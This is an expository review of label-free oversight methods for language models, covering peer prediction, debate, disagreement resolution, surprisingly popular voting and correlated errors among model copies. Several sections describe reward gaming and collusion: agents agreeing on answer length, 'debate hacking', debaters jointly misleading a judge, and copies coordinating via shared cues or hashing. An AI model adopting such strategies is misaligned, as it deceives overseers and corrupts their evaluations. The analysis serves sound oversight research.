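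Language models in training learn from rewards instead of calculating an equilibrium. Qiu and colleagues infer from their theorem that training on peer prediction scores gives models an incentive to converge on honest answers. But the theorem compares the payoffs of equilibria and does not describe how training would reach one.

Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, studied agents that learn how to report from their past payoffs. A learner has *no regret* if, in the long run, its average payoff is at least as high as the best fixed strategy would have earned. They proved that no payment rule based on a limited number of recent reports leads every pair of no-regret learners to report honestly. In their counterexample, the agents agree on a sequence of answers in advance and ignore their signals.

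They also found a more encouraging result for yes-or-no questions under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payments. If two learners choose strategies by accumulated reward, and favor the one with the highest total strongly enough, they converge either to both being honest or to both swapping "yes" and "no". Once honesty has earned both learners a large total, they use it more often, which earns them still more. However, the learners could choose only among honesty, swapping, always "yes" and always "no", so they could not base their answers on some other feature of the question.

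Experiments with people have given mixed results. In *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014), participants played a repeated game. Under peer prediction rules, players coordinated on uninformative equilibria, but without peer prediction, most were consistently truthful. Other studies have found truthful reporting under peer prediction rules.

### When answer length pays better than correctness

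Empty agreement is easiest to remove when it comes from constant answers, and harder to remove when it comes from shared signals that take little effort to observe, such as the awning in the restaurant example.

Suppose Alice and Bob label many solutions "right" or "wrong", and half are right. Each judges correctness with 80% accuracy and they err independently, so they agree on 68% of the solutions. Half of the solutions are also long, and length is unrelated to correctness. Each agent can tell long from short with 98% accuracy. If both label long solutions "right" and short ones "wrong", they agree on 96%. Labels for different solutions match half the time in either case, so the correction subtracts 0.5:

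| | Bob judges correctness | Bob judges length |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alice judges correctness | 0.18, 0.18 | 0, 0 |
| Alice judges length | 0, 0 | 0.46, 0.46 |

Constant answers would earn zero, but judging length earns about 2.6 times as much as judging correctness. That ratio rises to about 6.6 under Kong's determinant rule and to eight under the mutual information rule.

Judging correctness is still an equilibrium, and agents that start by doing it may continue. But the equilibrium is fragile, because Alice does better by switching to judging length if she thinks there is more than a 28% chance that Bob has switched.

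The problem gets worse as questions get harder. If both agents could judge correctness perfectly, they would earn 0.50 points, slightly more than by judging length. Once their accuracy falls below 98%, they would earn more by judging length, and developers want label-free methods for questions on which accuracy may be much lower. Effort can also make judging length the better choice. If the effort of judging correctness is equivalent to losing even 0.05 points, perfectly accurate agents would net only 0.45, less than they would by judging length.

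*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves a general version of this argument. It considers peer grading, where students can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical errors at a glance. It shows that for every rule that works with three or more agents and needs no advance knowledge of how signals are distributed, there is a setting in which honest reporting of quality is not the equilibrium with the highest reward.

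The proof takes two signals that the rule can elicit and labels the one that earns the higher reward "length" and the other "quality". The rule uses only the reports, so it would give the same rewards if the two signals were swapped. If observing quality takes effort, there is a setting in which *every* agent prefers the equilibrium based on length. The theorem shows only that such settings exist, so a developer would still have to find out whether a particular set of questions is one of them.

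Removing length from the payment would not be enough, because agents could use other features instead. Gao and his co-authors point out that agents could *hash* an item's description, which means applying a fixed formula that turns the text into a seemingly random number. Agents who use the same formula get the same number. The researchers' remedy is to compare some reports with trusted evaluations, which requires a few labels.

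Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated several payment rules on three million assessments from online courses. Under all of them, the extra reward for effort was fairly small because honest graders often disagreed. Even a small reward for reporting a signal that takes little effort to observe could therefore compete with the extra reward for effort.

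In debate, Alice and Bob have no shared reason to judge by length. If Alice defends a wrong solution because it is long, Bob gains by pointing out the mistake. Length can influence the judge instead, as very long critiques did in early runs of Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiment.

### The price of rewarding persuasion

Bob loses 0.6 points on average if he argues for "Sydney", so he would choose "Canberra" if the rules let him. If an experiment assigns him "Sydney", he can only do better by making the judge err more often. Reducing the judge's accuracy from 80% to 50% would cut his average loss to zero. Alice has the easier side, but she would also score higher with a fabricated quotation than with a sound argument if the judge found the quotation more convincing.

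Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*, call this behaviour "debate hacking". They had Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini debate whether another model's responses contained errors. Competitive debate usually raised precision (the share of reported errors that were real) but severely reduced recall (the share of real errors that were reported). In the worst case, the overall result was 15% below a single model's. Debaters misread the task's requirements in their own favour, made overconfident claims and steered the argument towards side issues.

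When the researchers told the debaters to collaborate, the results were up to 4% better than a single model's. In the same prompts, the researchers also told the debaters to quote evidence, identify a possible flaw in their own claims and state their confidence, so some of the gain may have come from those instructions rather than the change of goal.

They also argue mathematically that when dishonest debaters compete, an ideal judge can end up no better off than if it had read only the initial answers, and that collaboration can improve on this. But they compare the worst equilibrium under competition with the best one under collaboration, so their definitions already favour collaboration.

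### Resolving the disagreement instead

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing debate with a procedure based on human mediation. Two models, called consultants, answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the *crux*, the premise, step or smaller question that divides them. Each then updates its confidence, either keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

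The researchers tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one consultant was initially right. Choosing between the two at random would therefore score 50%. The table gives average accuracy with two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B:

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
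| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Independent advice from both | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of consultants, judge and benchmark, and the advantage was statistically significant in eight. But debate was a weak baseline, since it did no better than choosing between the consultants at random. With GPT-4o and Claude, disagreement resolution was less accurate than showing the judge two independent sets of arguments. A developer who knew which consultant was stronger could have done slightly better overall by always accepting its first answer.

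The judge had almost no influence on the result, because the consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. Accuracy therefore depended mainly on which consultant changed its answer. GPT-4o switched to the other answer in 86% of its recorded turns, so when it was paired with Claude, the outcome depended mostly on Claude. When both consultants settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an *agreement trap*, the judge was unlikely to reject it.

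The researchers attribute the procedure's success partly to consultants' confidence, which they say is well calibrated when consultants move towards the truth. The average squared error of that confidence was about 0.1 when a consultant kept or adopted the right answer and 0.5 when it kept or adopted the wrong one. But the researchers recorded "high" confidence as 75%, so a consultant whose confidence was always high would have errors of about 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The figures are therefore weak evidence that consultants were more confident when they were right.

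Stronger judges may also make better use of an argument. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, disagreement resolution was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the two stronger groups.

In these experiments, the researchers gave the consultants instructions rather than training them, and assumed that they would generally follow those instructions. If a developer trained the consultants with a reward for agreeing, they would be playing the coordination game again, and quickly agreeing on "Sydney" would earn as much reward as quickly agreeing on "Canberra".

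### Outside interests and influence between peers

The zero-sum argument assumes that debaters care only about winning. Suppose Alice and Bob each also gain one point if the judge concludes that Sydney is the capital, perhaps because earlier training gave them a goal that this belief serves. The judge accepts any answer that neither of them disputes and otherwise still picks the truth 80% of the time:

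| | Bob reports "Canberra" | Bob reports "Sydney" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alice reports "Canberra" | 0, 0 | 0.8, −0.4 |
| Alice reports "Sydney" | −0.4, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

Telling the truth is still an equilibrium, but misleading the judge together is now one too, and both agents prefer it. The developer could raise the stakes so that the winner takes two points from the loser. Either agent could then earn 1.4 points by breaking the agreement and telling the truth, which is more than the one point from keeping it. To set the stakes, the developer has to know roughly how large the outside interest is, as with Miller's payments.

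Peer prediction is instead vulnerable to influence between peers. If Bob can copy Alice's labels, she can label every solution by coin toss and they will each earn 0.50, compared with 0.18 for honest work. Training can also create influence more slowly, because Bob's reward depends on Alice's reports. If she begins to favour long answers, his training will push him to favour them too, even if he never sees her labels.

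Keeping the agents apart while they answer prevents copying but doesn't make their reports independent. In their proof for Peer Elicitation Games, Chen, Zhu and colleagues assume that the discriminators' judgements are independent once the truth is fixed, on the grounds that each model processes its input separately. But an answer's length can influence the judgements of two models that never communicate, so those judgements can still be correlated once the truth is fixed.

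## What each method does with a common misconception

Agents can also agree on a falsehood because each sincerely believes it, without copying anyone, looking for an easy shared signal or wanting to deceive. Most people who think Sydney is the capital of Australia have never learned otherwise. A belief like this is a *common misconception*, and the methods handle it differently.

Suppose agents judge 100 yes-or-no claims, half of them true. What most agents believe is correct for 80 of the claims and wrong for the other 20, of which ten are true and ten are false. Agents A and B share the popular belief about every claim and report it. Agent C knows the truth about every claim and also knows what most agents believe. A large language model may well be like C, because its training text contains both the misconceptions and the corrections.

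### The best-informed agent earns the least

A and B agree on every claim, answering "true" 50 times and "false" 50 times. The determinant of their table of joint probabilities is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0 × 0 = 0.25, and their reports share one bit of information. If C reports the facts, it agrees with B on only 80 claims:

| | B reports "true" | B reports "false" |
|---|---:|---:|
| C reports "true" | 0.4 | 0.1 |
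| C reports "false" | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The determinant is now 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15, and the reports share 0.278 bits. If C repeats the popular belief instead, its reports match B's perfectly. Under four of the rules from earlier sections, C then earns more from each peer:

| Rule | C reports the facts | C repeats the popular belief |
|---|---:|---:|
| Output agreement | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Agreement minus chance agreement | 0.30 | 0.50 |
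| Squared determinant | 0.0225 | 0.0625 |
| Mutual information | 0.278 bits | 1 bit |

When C is honest, the mutual information reward is 0.556 bits in total for C and 1.278 bits each for A and B, so the only agent that knows the facts receives the least.

Training would act on individual claims. Suppose a predictor model has learned that C and B agree 80% of the time. C scores log₂(0.8/0.5), or about +0.68 bits, when its answer matches B's, and log₂(0.2/0.5), or about −1.32 bits, when it doesn't. On each of the 20 misconceptions, C would score two bits more for the popular answer than for the correct one, so the reward would push C towards wrong answers on claims it would otherwise get right.

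C does better if some of its peers also know the facts. An honest C shares one bit with each honest, informed peer and 0.278 bits with each uninformed one. If C repeats the popular belief, the two figures swap. C therefore scores higher by being honest only when its informed peers outnumber its uninformed ones, which is close to what a majority vote needs to be correct.

This seems to contradict the theorem that honesty is an equilibrium. But in their proof, Qiu and colleagues consider only deviations in which an agent applies some function to its own answer, such as swapping "true" and "false". C's reports instead depend on what most agents believe, so C may report "true" for one claim and "false" for another when it knows both are true.

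The data-processing inequality still holds if C's signal includes both the facts and the popular belief, because the combined signal shares a full bit of information with B's report. But C's yes-or-no answer can't convey both, and only the popular belief helps predict B's report. The rater who found a meal acceptable but could post only "good" or "bad" had the same problem.

With longer answers, C could write "The capital is Canberra, but most people think it is Sydney." A good predictor model would use the second half to predict B's answer, so including the truth would neither lower nor raise C's score. C would earn the same score by writing only "most people think it is Sydney." This may be one reason Qiu and colleagues found a negative correlation between scores and accuracy in general knowledge, but they didn't test this explanation.

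### Votes, probes and coherent labels

A majority vote among A, B and C is right on 80 claims. Adding more agents like A and B leaves the result at 80, and a majority reward does not reward C for its correct answers on the other 20. Mytsyk and colleagues cite a 2026 warning by Denisov-Blanch and others that polling language models does not consistently improve accuracy and can amplify misconceptions the models share.

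A model's activations might have one direction that represents "true" and another that represents "widely believed". Popular belief, like Alice's opinions in the earlier probe experiments, gives a claim and its negation opposite labels. A probe fitted by contrast-consistent search can therefore reach a loss of zero with either direction, although the first is right on 100 claims and the second on only 80.

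The loss could favour truth slightly if the model represents the *share* of people who believe a claim. If 70% of people believe it, the probabilities would be 0.7 and 0.3, and the confidence term would add a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09. A direction for what the majority believes would avoid this penalty.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) also casts some doubt on negation consistency itself. It reports tests of 16 open models, which didn't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically and had a third kind of signal for statements that are neither. Common probing methods failed to find a direction for truth that was reliable and carried over to new settings. If a model doesn't represent falsehood as the opposite of truth, a probe that relies on negation consistency may find something other than truth.

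Internal coherence maximization could also settle on either truth or popular belief, because labels based on popular belief satisfy the usual contradiction rule too. Under the formula in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the search should favour whichever makes the labels more predictable.

A small difference in how confidently the model predicts the labels can decide whether ICM favors the facts or popular belief. Suppose the model predicts each label with 95% probability when the set follows the facts, and with 97% when it follows popular belief. With the published weight of 50, popular belief scores about 104 points higher over the 100 claims, which equals the penalty for 52 contradictory pairs. If the percentages were swapped, the facts would score higher by the same margin. ICM's high accuracy on TruthfulQA suggests that those models found true labels easier to predict,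 although its consistency rule in that test used the correct labels.

### Choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted

Voting can do better if the voters also predict the vote. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed choosing the answer that gets more votes than people predict, called the *surprisingly popular* answer. The paper's example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know Philadelphia is a large and historic city. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg and also expect to be outvoted.

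The researchers explain why this works by treating each person's evidence as the toss of a biased coin. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People know both percentages but not which case is real, so their forecasts of the share saying yes fall between 60% and 90%. Because Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual share is 60%, which is lower than the forecasts, so "no" is surprisingly popular.

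Asking people how confident they are can't replace the forecasts. Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions with the same votes and the same confidence but different correct answers. The second asks whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---:|---:|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
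| Average forecast of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

A rule that used only votes and confidence would have to give the same answer to both questions. The forecasts distinguish the two questions because everyone initially expects yes votes to be much more common in the Philadelphia case.

In tests with people on 490 questions, surprisingly popular voting made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. Respondents forecast a fairly even split, between 40% and 60%, on most of the general knowledge questions, which left the rule few chances to overturn a majority.

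In the worked example, the rule picks the right answer on all 100 claims if A and B each expect 95% of agents to agree with them and C forecasts the vote correctly. On a misconception, the average forecast for the popular answer is about 86%, but that answer gets only 67% of the votes, so C's answer wins. On the other 80 claims, the popular answer gets 100% of the votes against an average forecast of about 97%, so it wins.

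Prelec's truth serum, which rewards surprisingly common answers, would also give C a reason to be honest here. With natural logarithms, C earns about 1.26 for the truth on a misconception and 0.03 for the popular answer. C can convey both halves of its signal, the truth in its answer and what most agents believe in its forecast, instead of having to choose one. However, the serum's theorem does not strictly cover such a small group.

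Both results depend on C. Without it, the popular answer gets 100% of the votes against a forecast of 95%, and the misconception wins. The minority also has to be informed. Suppose a third of people believe a conspiracy theory and expect half of everyone to agree, while the rest expect only 5% to. The average forecast is 20%, less than the third who believe it, so the conspiracy theory is "surprisingly popular" and the rule selects it. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can select a wrong answer when the available evidence is incomplete or misleading.

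### Testing the rule on language models

The evidence from language models is less favourable to surprisingly popular voting. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) estimated models' forecasts from how often their answers occurred together across many questions, rather than asking for the forecasts directly. In a simulation with four agents that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, majority voting scored 85.1% on two-option questions and surprisingly popular voting 79.9%. The paper also proves that the correct answer has a smaller expected lead under surprisingly popular voting than under majority voting.

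Their explanation is that the rule corrects a systematic bias in human crowds that is weaker in capable language models. They therefore proposed an *inverse* rule, which uses the forecasts that a different answer from each model would have implied. The inverse rule scored 90.5% in the same simulation.

The theorem assumes that the agents' errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed, which rules out common misconceptions. When agents share a misconception, surprisingly popular voting can do better than the inverse rule. In the worked example, if the forecasts are estimated from the 100 claims, surprisingly popular voting ties exactly on each misconception, so breaking ties at random gives about 90 correct answers. The inverse rule chooses the misconception every time and gets 80 right, the same as a majority vote. The proof is a good reason to prefer the inverse rule when models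 make unrelated mistakes, but not when they share a false belief.

One of their experiments comes closer to this case. They selected questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, on which at least two of four models chose the same wrong option. Majority voting was right on 17.2% of these questions and the inverse rule on 18.7%. The best method, which weights each model by its accuracy as estimated without labels, was right on 24.8%. Voting was bound to do poorly on questions selected this way, but even the best method did no better than guessing among four options.

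Models asked directly for forecasts can underestimate how common an answer is. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), groups of AI agents discussed a policy that 80% of them privately opposed. Dissenting agents later underestimated this opposition, with average estimates of 66% for GPT-4o-mini, 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for Kimi-K2.7. Forecasts like these would make the dissenters' answer surprisingly popular whether or not it was right. The agents had just watched one another conform, so models that answer separately might forecast better.

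Mytsyk and colleagues cite a more encouraging result by Goel (2023), who found that surprisingly likely responses were more truthful on TruthfulQA. But in their own training method, all the respondents are samples from one model. If nearly all the samples reflect the same misconception, there may be no informed minority for the truth serum to reward.

### When the judge shares the misconception

Debate has an advantage on the 20 difficult claims, because the rules can assign someone to the true side even if nobody would have chosen it. The outcome then depends on whether that debater can show the judge the error. It is easy to show that 57 isn't prime, but a judge who is sure that Sydney is Australia's capital and has no trusted source to consult may have only the debaters' conflicting claims to go on.

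Let r be the judge's accuracy on the 80 ordinary claims and q its accuracy on the 20 misconceptions. A debate gives

80r + 20q

correct answers, compared with 80 for the vote. If debate leads the judge astray on 5% of the ordinary claims, it must correct more than 20% of the misconceptions to come out ahead. If it leads the judge astray on 10%, it must correct more than 40%.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, measured both effects with people who held strong prior beliefs. They recruited 34 judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views. The judges assessed 121 factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds and cited sources, and the judges could question them. In the comparison condition, a single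 adviser argued for a side chosen at random:

| Judges' prior beliefs | Before debate | After debate | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. The paper's abstract instead reports debate's margin over the single adviser, which was 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptics, the latter not statistically significant. The margins differ mostly because the adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds climate claims and gives debate's margin as 4% to 10% across the two topics.

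The two groups began with almost the same accuracy, so a sceptical outlook did little to show which judges were wrong about a particular claim. The judges' initial confidence was more informative. Debate corrected 61.5% of wrong answers held with low confidence, but only 33.3% of those held with strong confidence. It also overturned 11.8% of correct answers held with low confidence and 13.1% of those held with strong confidence.

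In the worked example, the low-confidence figures give about 83 correct answers, slightly better than the vote, while the strong-confidence figures give about 76, which is worse. This is only an illustration, because the rates come from other claims. In the actual study, debate helped because the judges started with many more errors to correct.

A single adviser can correct a misconception better than debate if the adviser happens to be right, but much of debate's value was in protecting judges' correct beliefs. When a single adviser argued for the truth against a judge's wrong answer, the judge switched to the right answer 74.7% of the time. But when the adviser argued for a falsehood against a judge's correct answer, only 49.3% of the judges' final answers were still right.

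In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied a different prior belief, that the AI is usually right. They told 192 participants that a model was correct most of the time and let them discuss difficult questions with it. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved accuracy on questions the model had answered wrongly, but not overall. In a second study, participants became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when those answers were wrong.

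Model judges can be harder to correct than people. Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold either a true or a false general belief about a topic, then had them judge debates about specific claims. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before debate to 8.1% after it, and GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%. Because the models were instructed to hold these beliefs, a judge that kept a false one may have been doing as it was told.

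Letting such judges discuss a debate did not reliably help the informed ones. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges who had been given the true belief abandoned the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while minority judges given the false belief switched to the correct answer 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, with rates of 11.1% and 27.8%.

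### TruthfulQA and the misconceptions of newer models

Researchers from the University of Oxford and OpenAI introduced TruthfulQA in 2021, and it was the standard test of misconceptions for several years. *TriEval* (2026) describes it as 817 questions designed to make language models confidently state falsehoods. One question asks which cities get less rain than Boston. A model that has learned to imitate human writing may repeat a popular mistake even if its training text also contains the correction.

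The benchmark is now a limited measure of what new models believe, because its questions and answers have been public for years. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* notes that commercial chat models are probably already heavily optimised for such tests. Scoring can also mislead, as when *TriEval* required a single-letter answer and recorded a format failure because Claude Haiku gave the right option in a full sentence.

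More recent evidence suggests that large models get most questions of this kind right. In Carro and colleagues' debates, each false statement fits a wrong general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Before seeing any debate, and without being told what to believe, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and two Gemini models chose the true statement 85% to 93% of the time.

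Smaller models are less dependable. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 open models with up to 32 billion parameters and measured each option's popularity using Wikipedia. The models tended to choose well-known options over less popular correct ones, much as people choose Philadelphia when asked for the capital of Pennsylvania. The bias was strongest on questions built around a popular wrong answer, where choosing popular options correlated at −0.89 with being right. That design makes a negative correlation likely, so the overall preference for popular options is better evidence of the bias.

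The large models therefore resemble C more than A on misconceptions that people have already corrected. They usually know the fact, but the instructions in Carro and colleagues' experiment could still make them report the opposite. A reward for matching less informed peers might do the same. If experts share a misconception, a model that has learned from them is more likely to resemble A, and a benchmark would count its mistake as correct.

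## Copies of one model: shared errors and collusion

The easiest way to get several agents is to run several copies of one model, as Qiu and colleagues did in most of their tests. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens any method that treats their agreement as evidence. They also share one set of parameters, so training changes all of them at once and can lead them to coordinate without communicating.

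### How many votes a group is worth

Agents have *correlated errors* when they make mistakes on the same questions and in the same direction more often than chance would produce. A formula from survey statistics converts a group of n such agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

Here r is the average correlation between two agents' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same questions. For 15 models with r = 0.5, the formula gives 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.5) = 15/8, or about 1.9 votes.

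*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of an average. If each model is right with probability p, a single vote has variance p(1 − p), and each pair of votes has covariance r × p(1 − p). The average of n votes therefore has variance

p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) r) / n

The effective number is the number of independent votes whose average would vary by the same amount:

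| Models | r = 0.1 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 2.0 |

Each column approaches a limit of 1/r. With r = 0.5, a million models would count as no more than two independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) concludes that adding judges can increase independent evidence only up to a limit while their errors stay positively correlated.

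The formula describes how much the average varies, which doesn't determine how often the majority is right. In an earlier example, a model was right 90% of the time on 60 questions and 15% of the time on 40 others. The correlation between its samples across the whole test is about 0.56, so 15 samples are equivalent to 1.7 independent votes, and their majority is right about 60% of the time. Suppose instead that 15 models, each right 60% of the time, all give the same answer on 56% of questions and vote independently on the rest. The correlation is the same, but the majority is right about 68% of the time. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula gives an exact variance ratio for the raw errors only if every model's errors have the same variance.

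### What researchers have measured

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% predicted for independent voters with the same error rates. The models were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 29 of those (9.1%), compared with about 0.02% predicted for independent voters.

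The correct label in this test was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a similar figure for a very different task, estimating that five models provided about as much information as 1.6 independent evaluations.

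Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used published answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. A correlation between errors doesn't show this. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, such pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

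More accurate models agreed on more of their errors. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement, while coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging, and point to other research that found similar internal representations in different models. Their regression doesn't identify the cause. Part of the effect may arise because weak models miss many easy questions for various reasons, while strong models miss mainly those with a tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key would also contribute, because strong models would agree on the right answer and the benchmark would mark them wrong.

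Shared errors also appear in current models and outside English. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers don't compare this with chance, and it is unclear how they treated questions that only one or two models missed, where agreement is automatic or easy.

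A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, better than 11 of the models but worse than the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 90.5%. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know which model was best, so voting could still be a sensible choice. Manrique and colleagues also report that on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right, and infer that the group "knows" the answer even when the vote misses it. This inference is weak, because at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

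### Shared errors in peer prediction, voting and debate

In peer prediction, shared errors look like shared knowledge. Suppose two agents judge many claims, half of them true, and each is right 80% of the time, with errors equally common on true and false claims. Their pay depends on how far their errors overlap:

| Correlation between errors | Agreement | Agreement minus chance | Mutual information |
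|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 68% | 0.18 | 0.10 bits |
| 0.5 | 84% | 0.34 | 0.37 bits |
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |

Accuracy is 80% in every row, but the mutual information reward is ten times as large in the last row as in the first. A third agent, Cara, is a different model that is also right 80% of the time and errs independently. If the two original agents are copies with identical errors, each earns about 1.10 bits in total, while Cara earns 0.19, even though all three are equally accurate. A developer who trained on the highest-scoring answers would mostly be training on the copies' answers, including their mistakes.

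In voting, shared errors produce wrong majorities, and the worst cases are unanimous. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gives a formula for how often all M models in a group agree on the same wrong answer:

sᴹ × average of (1 − p)ᴹ

Here p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, which varies from question to question, and s is the chance that a model picks the most tempting wrong answer when it errs. Suppose four models are right 70% of the time on average and s is 80%. If p is the same for every question, they agree on a wrong answer about 0.3% of the time. If p varies enough to give an error correlation of 0.4, this rises to 3.8% under Liu's model. Voting can't correct any of these cases, and a developer who treats unanimity as a sign of reliability would be least likely to check them.

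In debate, Bob may miss the flaw in Alice's argument because he would have made the same mistake. Suppose each gets 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, Bob shares Alice's error on 20% of the questions she gets wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, he shares it on 60%. Bob may do better than these figures suggest, because the reward for winning gives him a reason to search for a flaw, and searching may reveal mistakes he would have made himself. But neither debater can tell the judge about a flaw that both miss.

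A judge with the same weaknesses makes this worse. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when they matched its own.

Reading another copy's answer can also strengthen an error. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) sampled each model's answers to arithmetic problems to find its most common wrong answer. They then showed the model either that answer or another wrong one, attributed to a calculator or a user. The other answer was about as far from the truth and matched the common one in whether its last digit was correct, so it was no easier to rule out.

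All nine models in this experiment accepted their own typical error more often than other wrong answers. Gemma-4-31B accepted it 65.4% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the others. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters accepted it 99% of the time, compared with 63% to 66%. The gap was only six percentage points for Qwen3-4B, which accepted almost anything. Since copies of a model share the same typical error, they are likely to suggest the mistakes that other copies are most likely to accept.

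Kawada and Kellis also found that models often adopted answers they could recognise as wrong. In logic puzzles, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the invalid answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. This is some reason to prefer debate, where Bob's job is to check, to a discussion in which each model reads the others' answers before giving its own.

### When a change to one copy changes them all

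Shared errors need no incentive. In collusion, by contrast, agents change their reports because they earn more by changing together.

The equilibrium theorems for peer prediction concern whether one agent would gain by abandoning honesty while the others stay honest. That suits reviewers like Ana and Ben, who decide separately. If Alice and Bob are copies with shared parameters, an update that changes how Alice answers changes Bob in the same way, so neither can deviate alone. The relevant comparison is then between the rewards of different shared policies.

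When agents share a signal that is easy to judge, a dishonest policy can earn more reward than an honest one. In the earlier example, two agents each earned 0.18 points when both judged correctness and 0.46 when both judged length. An agent that switched to length while the other still judged correctness earned zero, but two copies that switch together more than double their reward.

Training may or may not find this policy. Suppose each copy independently judges length on a random fraction x of the batches and correctness on the rest. Its average reward is

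(1 − x)² × 0.18 + x² × 0.46

This falls from 0.18 to about 0.13 as x rises to 28%, and only then starts to climb. Training that changes the policy gradually would have to cross this dip. But suppose both copies choose according to something they can both see, such as the subject of the batch. They then always switch on the same batches, and the average becomes

(1 − x) × 0.18 + x × 0.46

which rises from the start. A developer who ran the training several times and kept the highest-scoring model would also favour the coordinated policy, however it had arisen.

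Copies can agree on such a cue without communicating. Separate agents that want to match by hashing an item's description must first agree on a formula, but copies all have any formula that one of them has learned. A model that knows its peers are copies could also reason that they will probably reach the same decision.

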